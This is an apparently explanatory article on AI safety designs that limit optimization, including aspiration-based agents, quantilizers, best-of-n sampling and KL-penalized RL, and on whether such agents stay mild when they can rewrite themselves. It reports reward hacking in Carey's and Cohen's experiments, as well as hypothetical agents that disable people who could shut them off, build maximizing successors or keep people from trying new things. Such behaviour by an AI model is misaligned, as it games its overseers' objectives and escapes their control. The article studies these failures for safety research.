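Heitzig and colleagues want an agent that hits the target on average without going to such extremes. Before acting, the agent uses its model of the world to work out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state, and after each action. These form the state's or action's feasible range. Then, at each step, it does the following:

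1. For each action, it sets an aspiration as close to its current one as the action's feasible range allows.
2. It picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than its current one and one whose aspiration is no lower.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal its current aspiration.
4. It acts, sees which state results, and sets its new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's feasible range as the old one had in the action's range.

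In their example, an AI butler has to get 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which fails to reach the market in time on one trip in three. At the market it can buy three or six apples. Walking therefore has a feasible range of 3 to 6 apples on average, public transport has a range of 2 to 4, and staying at home gives 0.

If the butler considers walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples. If it takes public transport instead, its aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the range from 2 to 4. At the market, it sets its new aspiration a quarter of the way up the range from 3 to 6, at 3.75. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise.

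| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 |

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the original aspiration if that aspiration is feasible and the model predicts the world correctly. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. The random choice in step 3 and the rescaling in step 4 both preserve the average. With public transport, for example, the aspiration is 3.75 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which again averages 2.5.

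The guarantee covers only the average. For a household that shops every week and stores its apples, errors in either direction roughly cancel out, but if a task is done only once, there are no later rounds to offset an error. The method also allows some extreme behaviour. If the agent takes an action whose range excludes its aspiration, it acts as a maximizer or minimizer from then on. For instance, the butler that walks to the market buys as few apples as it can.

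*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to goals that involve several measures, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each. The agent's aspiration is then a set of acceptable averages, which can shrink as it acts. An agent that at first accepts anything above a threshold may later aim for a range that excludes the maximum, so it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

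### What the target leaves open

Critics of these designs point out that a modest goal can still lead to drastic action. An agent whose goal is to make exactly a trillion paperclips may disable anyone who could switch it off before it finishes. Choosing at random among the plans that meet the target offers little protection if most of those plans begin with gaining power.

Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom left by the target to favour safer actions. One of their criteria measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause disorder. Another measures how far it departs from a default policy, which it might learn by watching people. They advise against minimizing these measures, since that would bring back the pressure towards extremes. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with a bias towards actions with lower scores. A quantilizer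 also limits optimization by choosing at random, but it ranks actions drawn from a trusted base distribution.

If the agent judged successors only by the target, it would approve of any successor that met the target on average, including one that tossed a weighted coin to choose between the ice age and the greenhouse. The agent would then be reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, much like the ordinary satisficer. Its safety criteria would have to apply to the choice of successor too.

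*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* assumes away part of this problem by requiring programmers to fix the decision algorithm in advance instead of letting it emerge from training. Heitzig and colleagues concede in a footnote that the agent might still cause others to maximize something on its behalf, but they leave a rule against this outside the scope of their project. Such a rule would be hard to state because, as *Mild optimization* observes, even someone who installs a thermostat is forcing part of the world towards a chosen state. The rule would have to separate acceptable devices of this kind from dangerous ones.

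## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

Maximizers and satisficers take their utility function as given. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for cases where that function leaves out something important, rather than for agents that lack time or knowledge.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI that maximizes its winnings on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would choose its trades differently:

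1. It starts from a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a human trader would take it.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility, using the flawed utility function.
3. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

With q = 0.01, the agent acts like a human trader on a day from their best 1%, as measured by the utility function. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the distribution includes. Rostek studies a similarly named rule that applies the quantile to the payoffs of each gamble rather than to a ranked list of actions.

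*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect of the fraction with an AI system that can give three answers to a question. The system's score for each answer mixes true quality with something irrelevant.

| Answer | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

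A maximizer always gives answer C, the worst of the three. Imitating the base distribution gives an average quality of 0.74. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 samples from the top half of that distribution, which contains all of C's 2% and 48 of A's 49 percentage points, so it gives C 4% of the time and averages 0.88. With q = 0.1 it gives C 20% of the time and averages 0.80. With q = 0.05 the average falls to 0.70, which is worse than imitation, and with q = 0.02 it gives C every time.

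### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function omits, with c(a) never below zero. Restricting the base distribution to its top fraction q multiplies the probabilities there by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

An action on the boundary may be only partly inside the top fraction, but this only lowers its probability. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

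Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. For example, if the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's is at most 0.1.

The expected harm reaches this limit when all of the harm lies in the top 1%. Suppose people take some high-scoring action once in 100,000 choices, and it does 100 units of hidden harm. The quantilizer takes it once in 1,000 choices, so its expected harm is 0.1 units per choice. A maximizer might take it every time. The quantilizer's protection doesn't depend on identifying which action is harmful.

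No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. If a rule gave any action more than 1/q times its base probability, the guarantee would fail for a cost function that put all the harm on that action. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore stay within that limit, and the way to maximize expected utility within it is to give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed before moving to lower-ranked ones, as a quantilizer does.

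Simon's way of searching turns out to be a form of quantilization if the agent draws its options at random from γ, because the option it accepts is then a random draw from the top fraction. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the accepted option is worth 1 − q/2 on average. With a base cost of k, the agent can therefore count on at least

1 − q/2 − k/q

This is the formula for Simon's search with the hidden cost in place of the cost of a look, so the best fraction is again q = √(2k). For k = 0.001, the best q is about 0.045, which guarantees 0.955 after hidden costs. A stricter q of 0.01 guarantees only 0.895. So a designer can reasonably want an agent that stops at "good enough", even if looking further takes no effort.

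### Taking the best of n samples

An agent can get a similar guarantee without knowing the whole base distribution. It draws n actions from the distribution, calculates the expected utility of each, and takes the best. AI researchers call this best-of-n sampling and often use it to choose among a language model's answers.

The agent can take an action only if it appears among the n samples. The chance of that is at most n times the chance that a single draw produces it, so

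P(a) ≤ n · γ(a)

If an agent picks the best of n options sampled from the base distribution, its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution, by the same argument as before. With 100 samples, a base cost of 0.001 becomes at most 0.1. An agent that can evaluate only 100 options therefore has a guarantee that a faster agent would lose by evaluating a million, since the bound would rise to 1,000.

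The quantilizer gets slightly more utility for the same factor. If no two actions tie, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks actions with an average rank of 99.5%, while the best of 100 samples has an average rank of about 99.0% and falls outside the top 1% in 37% of cases. But the sampler needs only 100 evaluations. If q is one in a billion, even finding a suitable action by sampling would take a quantilizer about a billion draws. A cleverer search might find one sooner, but it would not pick actions in proportion to their base probabilities, so the bound would no longer apply. LessWrong's *Quantilization* therefore treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a practical design.

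In *soft* best-of-n sampling, the agent picks among its n samples at random, favouring those with higher scores. It still picks one of n draws, so the factor of n holds. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as n grows, the resulting distribution approaches the base distribution reweighted exponentially by score, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Researchers usually measure the agent's distance from the base distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times likelier the agent is to take each of its actions than the base distribution is. A common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds that the true divergence levels off as n grows when there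 are few possible outputs. With ten equally likely outputs, it cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.3.

A limit on this average is much weaker than a cap on every action. An agent with a KL limit of 3.6 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 30% if it left its other choices nearly unchanged. Best-of-100 sampling can't raise that probability above one in 10,000.

### Choosing many times in a row

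The 1/q factor compounds if an agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With q = 0.5, each choice can become up to twice as likely, so a particular sequence of 20 choices can become up to about a million times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

Taylor illustrates the danger with a program that buys or sells one share every minute. In the base distribution, each choice has a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution, but together the trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI, which random trading would almost never produce.

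The agent could instead quantilize over whole sequences of actions, which keeps the factor at 1/q but yields less utility. Suppose an agent plays two games, each with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and q is 1/8. If it quantilizes each game separately, it earns 1.875 on average, but some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely. If it quantilizes over pairs, it earns 1.667 on average, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

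An agent can quantilize step by step if the total hidden harm is the sum of the harms from each step. Each step's expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level, so the same bound holds for the total. This doesn't cover the trading program, because its harm comes from the pattern of trades rather than any single trade.

Vanessa Kosoy extended the additive case in 2018 to tasks in which an action changes the situations the agent will face later. The agent moves through a set of states and earns a reward in each, but each state may also carry a hidden penalty. All the designer knows is that the penalty averages at most η under a trusted policy σ. If Z(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, with later time discounted, then policy π guarantees

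average reward − η · maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

Kosoy calls a policy *quantilal* if it maximizes this quantity. The ratio appears because the worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor.

Suppose the trusted policy spends 90% of its time in state A, 9% in B and 1% in C, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. If η is 0.01 and the agent can divide its time freely, staying in C guarantees 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. Spending 90% of its time in B and 10% in C guarantees 0.82 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.72, the highest guarantee it can achieve.

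In most tasks the agent can't divide its time freely, because some states lead only to certain others. Kosoy proves that an algorithm can still find a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and that with a constant discount rate the policy needs to consider only the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, this policy may have to choose actions at random. The algorithm could handle the trading program only if each state included the full record of trades, and the number of states would then double every minute.

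### When quantilizing is the right response

The bound assumes that whatever the utility function omits is harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption and defines an action's true value as U + I, where U is the stated reward and I is everything the designer left out, good or bad. The designer has demonstrations of the task, in which I averages at least −k. The best method depends on what else the designer can rule out.

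| The designer can rule out | Best method | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benefits above c | Quantilize | average U of the top fraction − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Hidden losses above c | Maximize or imitate, whichever guarantees more | highest U − c, or average U of the demonstrations − k |
| Neither | Imitate | average U of the demonstrations − k |

If hidden losses can't exceed c, even a maximizer loses no more than c, so there is less need for caution. Hidden benefits are a problem because they can mask hidden harms in the demonstrations. If half of the demonstrated actions have large hidden benefits and the other half have equally large hidden harms, the two cancel on average, but the top fraction might contain only harmful actions. In the earlier example with evenly spread utilities and k = 0.001, allowing for a hidden benefit of even 0.01 lowers the best guarantee from 0.955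 to 0.862.

Quantilizing also has to improve on imitation enough to be worth the risk. If nearly all demonstrated actions have the same stated reward, the agent gains little by being selective and should imitate. The rule works best when fairly common actions score much better than average and when doing somewhat better than the demonstrators is good enough.

Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading reward. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the fraction q of demonstrations that scored highest on that reward, with q between 0.01 and 0.5.

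| Task | Demonstrations | Reward given to the agent | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | High score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The agents trained to maximize the reward exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the intended goal every time.

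The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. Only the hopper with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. In pinball, the only task where the theory gave quantilizing a guarantee, being more selective didn't clearly raise the game score, which suggests that the agents imitated the selected games poorly. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing a bad reward, but give only weak support for preferring it to imitation.

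### A base distribution that only imitates people

The cost bound is useful only if the base distribution has a low expected cost. If people regularly do something harmful that the utility function rewards, a quantilizer will do it more often than they do. Even if people act safely, the agent usually has only a model trained to predict them. If people never take some harmful action but the model assigns it a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take it as often as once in a hundred choices.

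*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent through rewards. Developers of language models often use RL with a KL penalty, which keeps the agent close to a model trained to predict human text. Training on human text makes that model unlikely to rule out things people do, but does much less to make it rule out things they never do.

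The proof uses an ideal Bayesian imitator that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about how people act. For any hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some new kind of event occurs and reward-maximizing behaviour afterwards. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two. An agent with a KL limit of about 14 nats can wait for the event and maximize reward from then on.

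A quantilizer is harder to mislead in this way if it makes a single choice among whole policies. With q = 0.01, a switch that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer. The quantilizer loses that protection if q is below a millionth or if it quantilizes each of many steps separately.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. It could depart from Mixtral's behaviour by a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and silence counted as neutral. It used much of its KL allowance at the start to establish this pattern, after which staying silent used very little.

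GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original Mixtral a better teacher than the agent in 85% of comparisons when the agent's limit was 10, and in 89% when it was 20. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agent was silent at least as often. The experiment didn't test quantilizers, and silence is a mild failure. But the result shows how an agent can adopt a simple behaviour that is only moderately unlikely under its base model.

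Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0, the imitator gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with whatever probability remains. As long as the set contains the true model, no action gets more probability than the human would give it. A quantilizer that capped each action at 1/q times these lower probabilities would regain its bound relative to the actual human. However, Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator, and it may need help often while its models still give different probabilities.

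### A maximizer with a few bits of output

A critic on LessWrong argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically the same as a maximizer that can describe its strategy in only log₂(1/q) bits, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 20 for q = one in a million. If the base distribution picks strategies by generating random code, a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q near 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, a list of around 2ⁿ random strategies probably includes one from the top 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, and its position in the list can be given in about n bits. The critic concluded that quantilizers are no more promising than limiting an AI's output, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

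The comparison is useful, but it covers how much utility the two agents achieve, not how much hidden harm they do. It also depends on what the bits describe. In a language that can express any program, 20 bits might be enough to specify a dangerous one. If the bits only choose among samples of human behaviour, the agent is doing best-of-n sampling. With 10 bits it picks the best of 1,024 samples, so no action is more than 1,024 times as likely as it was for a human. The objection therefore holds for a base distribution over arbitrary programs, but is much weaker for one based on what people do.

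### Too much capability for the objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves a more general result about capable agents with flawed objectives. One of its examples is a coding agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get any code accepted, so it would do little harm.

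Their first theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences that an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely:

information ≥ D(v, w) / p

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and w is roughly the value that results when a capable agent pursues an unrelated goal. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities v and w. p is the best chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome specified in advance, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula divides by p because most specified outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the list of alternatives must be long.

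If v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A designer could supply that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but this doesn't help if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. How far the result applies to real AI systems depends largely on how well they generalize from what people tell them.

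Their remedy resembles quantilization. The agent maximizes

λ · (expected stated reward) − (KL divergence from a base distribution)

where a larger λ means stronger optimization. The base distribution consists of the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some objective and some λ above zero make the agent do better than the base distribution on average. The only condition is that the base policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too much optimization leads to catastrophe and the right amount does some good. The three-answer example has the same shape, with quality rising from 0.74 to 0.88 and then falling to 0.4 as q shrinks.

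The theorem guarantees an improvement with the right λ but gives no method for finding it. Taylor's bound helps the designer choose q, although it doesn't guarantee any improvement in true value. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of k and the designer can accept one of C, then any q of at least k/C is safe enough. But k measures what the designer forgot to include, so the designer has to estimate it from how the demonstrators' actions turned out.

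## Would a quantilizer keep its randomness?

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can usually identify an action that its utility function ranks above the one it takes. If it can rewrite itself, always taking the top-ranked action seems like an easy improvement. The LessWrong entry *reflective stability* defines the term relative to some aspect of how an agent thinks, so a quantilizer could keep its utility function through every rewrite and still lose its randomness, which is the source of its safety guarantee.

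### The objection from randomness

Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 10 and an action worth 8, for an average of 9. Moving any probability from the second action to the first raises the average, so the agent does best to always take the first. *Infrafunctions Proofs* uses the same step to prove that, for an agent with a single bounded utility function U, a random mixture of options is optimal only if every option in the mixture is optimal. Usually only one option is, so an agent that counts only U will stop randomizing, even if the gain is tiny.

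Ordinary doubt about the utility function does not change this. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its favourite action does terrible harm. It can average over that chance to get one expected value for each action, and the proof then applies to those values. The agent might switch from its first choice to its second, but it would take the second every time. It would keep its randomness only if it had a kind of doubt that it couldn't average into one expected value per action.

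### Planning for the worst error

Alex Appel's reply from 2023 describes such an agent. It has a stated utility U and believes that the true utility V may differ from it, but by no more than ε on average under the base distribution γ:

Σ γ(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

The agent has no further beliefs about V, so it scores each way of choosing by the worst V that the limit allows, rather than assigning probabilities to the possible errors. Appel calls this kind of score an *infrafunction*. It takes a set of utility functions and gives each probability distribution the lowest expected utility that any function in the set assigns to it.

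As with Kosoy's quantilal policies, the worst case falls on whatever has grown by the largest factor. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), it can count on

Σ p(a) · U(a) − ε · maxₐ [p(a) / γ(a)]

Taylor had already shown that a quantilizer, for some q, maximizes this kind of guarantee. A small example shows why. Let ε be 0.4, and let the agent have four actions:

| Action | Base probability | Stated utility U |
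|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 |
| B | 19% | 9 |
| C | 20% | 8 |
| D | 60% | 5 |

| Way of choosing | Average U | Largest factor | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10.00 | 100 | −30.00 |
| Always B | 9.00 | 5.3 | 6.89 |
| Always C | 8.00 | 5 | 6.00 |
| Always D | 5.00 | 1.7 | 4.33 |
| Top 20% (A 5%, B 95%) | 9.05 | 5 | 7.05 |
| Top 40% (A 2.5%, B 47.5%, C 50%) | 8.53 | 2.5 | 7.53 |
| Copy the base distribution | 6.41 | 1 | 6.01 |

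Choosing at random from the top 40% has a better guarantee than always taking any one action in it, which could not happen with a single utility function. It happens here because a different V is worst for each action. One V can make B bad and another can make C bad, but the limit on the average error prevents any V from making both as bad as possible at once. An agent that randomizes loses at most 1 wherever the error falls, so by its own standard it would reject a rewrite that made it always take A or always take B.

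### How the doubt sets the amount of randomness

The best fraction depends on ε. In this example, the agent should always take A if ε is below 0.01, use the top 20% if ε is between 0.01 and 0.21, use the top 40% if ε is between 0.21 and 1.41, and copy the base distribution if ε is higher. So an agent that can keep learning about V, and expects ε to shrink, should also expect to become a maximizer. Appel's agent keeps its randomness because it believes it can never correct the error.

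The agent could also measure error in another way. Appel's generalization replaces the average error with

(Σ γ(a) · |U(a) − V(a)|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

where p is at least 1 and a larger p gives more weight to large errors. The best rule then multiplies each action's base probability by (U(a) − b)^(p − 1) if U(a) is above a threshold b, gives the other actions zero, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With p = 1 every action above the threshold gets the same factor, which is quantilizing. With p = 2 the factor rises in proportion to how far the action exceeds the threshold. As p grows without limit, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

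| What ε = 0.4 limits | A | B | C | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (p = 1) | 2.5% | 47.5% | 50% | 7.53 |
| Root-mean-square error (p = 2) | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0 | 8.18 |
| Largest error (p = ∞) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 9.60 |

The guarantees rise because the assumptions get stronger. An agent has no reason to randomize if it knows that its estimate of each action's value is off by at most 0.4. *Infrafunctions Proofs* describes its derivation of the best mixture as having only a "physics level of rigor", but ordinary calculus is enough for a finite list of actions like this one.

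A random rule gains little support from being the best response to some set of possible errors. A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* points out that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. To justify the rule, the agent or its designer needs reason to believe in the particular errors it guards against.

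### After the draw

If the agent reconsiders after every draw, its preference for a mixture would keep it from ever acting. Suppose it draws A. A alone guarantees −30, whereas a new draw guarantees 7.53, so the agent would draw again. It would do the same after B or C, since each also guarantees less than a new draw.

Appel's update rule prevents this. After each observation, the agent scores a continuation together with what it would have done if it had observed something else. If it carries out A, the whole plan still guarantees 7.53. If it planned to take B whenever it drew A, it would take B half the time, and the guarantee would fall to 7.45. Switching to C or D would also lower the guarantee, so the agent carries out A.

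The dynamic consistency theorem generalizes this. By its original standard, an agent does at least as well by continuing with its updated infrafunction as by rewriting itself to pursue any other utility function or infrafunction. This follows because the updated problem is the original problem with the rest of the plan held fixed. But the theorem assumes that the agent predicts its environment correctly and finds the best continuation, and a bounded agent can't count on doing either.

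The drawback of the update rule is that the agent's choice depends on things that did not happen. For example, a robot might have a smudged note from its owner, who wants either the kitchen cleaned or the garden tidied. It rains on half of all days, and the robot can't work in the garden when it rains. On a dry day, it can split its time between the two jobs, which is worth 5 whichever one the owner wants, or spend the whole day in the garden, which is worth 8 if the owner wants the garden tidied and 0 otherwise. On a wet day, cleaning the kitchen is worth 10 if the owner wants the kitchen cleaned and 0 otherwise.

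| On a wet day the robot would | On a dry day it | Average if the owner wants the kitchen | Average if the owner wants the garden | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean the kitchen | splits its time | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| clean the kitchen | works in the garden | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| do nothing | splits its time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| do nothing | works in the garden | 0 | 4 | 0 |

On a dry day, the robot should work in the garden if it would have cleaned the kitchen in the rain, and should split its time if it would have done nothing in the rain. It sees the same weather and has the same options in both cases. The robot therefore has to remember, or work out again, how it would have acted in other weather, just as the median agent that stuck to its original plan had to remember risks that were already over. With a long history, there are too many alternatives for a bounded agent to go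 through.

### What the error limit assumes

A critic of Appel's argument objected that the limit on average error hides most of the difficulty. If the limit holds, the critic said, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses a whole policy at the start is already safe from building something disastrous, even without infrafunctions. A policy that builds a harmful optimizer has a large gap between U and V, so the limit can hold only if that policy has a very low base probability.

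Suppose action A in the example is a plan to build an ordinary maximizer of U, and the true result is worse than the stated one by 1,000. With ε = 0.4, a plan with an error that large can have a base probability of at most 0.0004, so the agent that uses the top 40% would take it at most once in a thousand choices. But the table gives A a base probability of 1%, so the average error is at least 10, not 0.4. The agent still believes it is guaranteed 7.53 and would still refuse to change its rule, although it actually averages about −16.5.

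Gillen suggests getting the limit from data. The designer learns a distribution over possible utility functions, keeps some labelled examples out of training, and uses them to bound how badly the distribution fits on ordinary policies. The agent uses that bound to choose how strongly to optimize. The distribution stays fixed while the agent is in use, so the agent can't convince itself that it knows V. Under Gillen's measure of fit, the best rule sometimes also avoids the highest-scoring policies, so it isn't always a quantilizer.

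Bounds of this kind can be loose. Gillen cites one for a classifier of handwritten digits that allows an error rate of about 16%, when the true rate is around 1.8%. An agent with a bound nine times too high would randomize more than it needs to. In the example with four actions, the agent should use the top 20% if the true ε is 0.04, but a bound of 0.36 would lead it to use the top 40%.

A sample can also miss a rare disaster. If a type of plan has a base probability of 0.001, there is a 74% chance that 300 random examples contain none. Bounds from data usually depend on a limit on how bad any single case can be, and the designer doesn't know that limit for a plan that builds a powerful optimizer. When someone suggested that γ could describe an agent already known to be safe, the critic made the related point that learning this from experience requires running the agent many times, including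 its most dangerous behaviour.

### Plans that build an optimizer

In the exchange under Appel's argument, one participant began to say that every quantilizer must be reflectively stable, since it acts as though it believed the error limit, but then noticed a counterexample. The base distribution might itself consist of actions that turn the agent into something other than a quantilizer.

In a less extreme version, the distribution imitates capable people. *Mild optimization* observes that a sufficiently capable person eventually builds an AI to do the work, because that takes less effort, so the distribution would include plans to do the same. A plan to build a maximizer of U would rank near the top, above any plan to build a quantilizer, because the maximizer would get a great deal of U. The danger is the same as with the satisficer's maximizing helper, except that a quantilizer limits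 the probability of choosing such a plan.

Suppose plans of this kind have total base probability b and rank above everything else. A quantilizer then picks one with probability b/q if b is less than q, and always picks one if b is at least q.

| Base probability b | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

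A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore builds an optimizer in one task out of ten if people would do so in one out of a thousand. Over ten separate tasks, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once, and once may be enough if the new optimizer keeps running. If people would build an optimizer in one task out of a hundred, the quantilizer builds one in every task.

*Mild optimization* says that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer. The table supports this when b is much smaller than q. In that case the quantilizer usually acts without building a maximizer, though its rule doesn't penalize building one. The difference disappears when b reaches q.

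Best-of-n sampling changes the numbers only slightly. If b is 0.001, the best of 10 samples is such a plan 1% of the time, the best of 100 is one 9.5% of the time, and the best of 1,000 is one 63% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, in general, the effect of one more sample on the true quality of the choice depends on how true quality changes along the ranking, mostly near the top 1/n. A designer who tests an agent with 10 samples therefore learns mainly about the top tenth of its options, and much less about the top thousandth, which matters most when the agent draws 1,000.

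### Judging the successor's actions too

The critic thought infrafunctions could help with delegation in another way. If the agent evaluates the actions of anything it builds as it evaluates its own, it can work out that building a maximizing successor is a bad idea. In the example with four actions, a successor that always takes A guarantees −30, while one that draws from the top 40% guarantees 7.53. The agent would build the second for the same reason that it randomizes its own actions.

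This only works if the agent can recognize when a successor is leading it into unfamiliar territory. The critic proposed drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar policies and familiar states of the world, and letting the worst-case V fall sharply outside them. Simple boundaries are easier to learn from few examples and harder to exploit. But an agent that wants the world to stay inside them has a reason to stop people from leaving, for instance by preventing them from trying something new. An agent that judges only its own policies has less reason to interfere, but it can't use unfamiliar results as a warning about its successors.

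Even a successor that quantilizes may be less mild than its parent. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds another with the same q, and the second uses the first one's behaviour as its base distribution. The second then samples from the top 1% of the top 1%, or the top 0.01% of the original distribution. A third generation would sample from the top millionth, and could raise the probability of a dangerous plan by a factor of a million. According to *Mild optimization*, building an equally mild AI might count as a mild solution. To be equally mild, the successor must keep the original base distribution as well as the rule.

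### When the rule is stable

A quantilizer that judges itself by U alone, or by probabilities over possible utility functions, has a reason to drop its randomness. A quantilizer that plans for the worst error has a reason to stay random if it assumes a limit only on the average error, does not expect to correct the error later, and sticks to its original plan. An agent that meets these conditions approves of its rule whether or not the average error is actually within the assumed limit.

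Whether the rule survives in practice depends on the base distribution. A designer who wants a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to build an optimizer in at most one task out of a thousand needs b, the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution builds one, to be at most one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that from random samples alone, the designer would have to check about 300,000 plans, find none that builds an optimizer, and be able to recognize one if it appeared.

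It is easier to choose a base distribution that cannot contain the plan. If the distribution covers only what a person can do through a narrow interface, such as choosing one of four replies to a customer, then b may be zero, because the person could not rewrite the agent through that interface. The critic objected that listing permitted behaviours would restrict what the agent can achieve. For a general-purpose assistant that writes and runs code, designers can't rule out delegation so simply, because the code that does the task and the code that builds another optimizer come through the same interface.

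## What happens when an agent that makes errors can rewrite itself?

Most of the arguments about satisficers and quantilizers assume that the agent compares possible rewrites correctly, but a bounded agent will sometimes get this wrong. An ordinary mistake affects one action, but a mistaken rewrite can also replace the procedure that would have caught later mistakes, so a small error might grow from one version of the agent to the next.

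### A model of rewriting

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that, at every step, picks an action in the world and names the policy that will pick its next action. If it names its current policy, nothing changes. In a second version of the model, the agent names its next utility function, and its next policy is whatever that function favours. The agent can make any rewrite it can name at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but an agent that refuses harmful rewrites when all of them are available will also refuse them when only some are.

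Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

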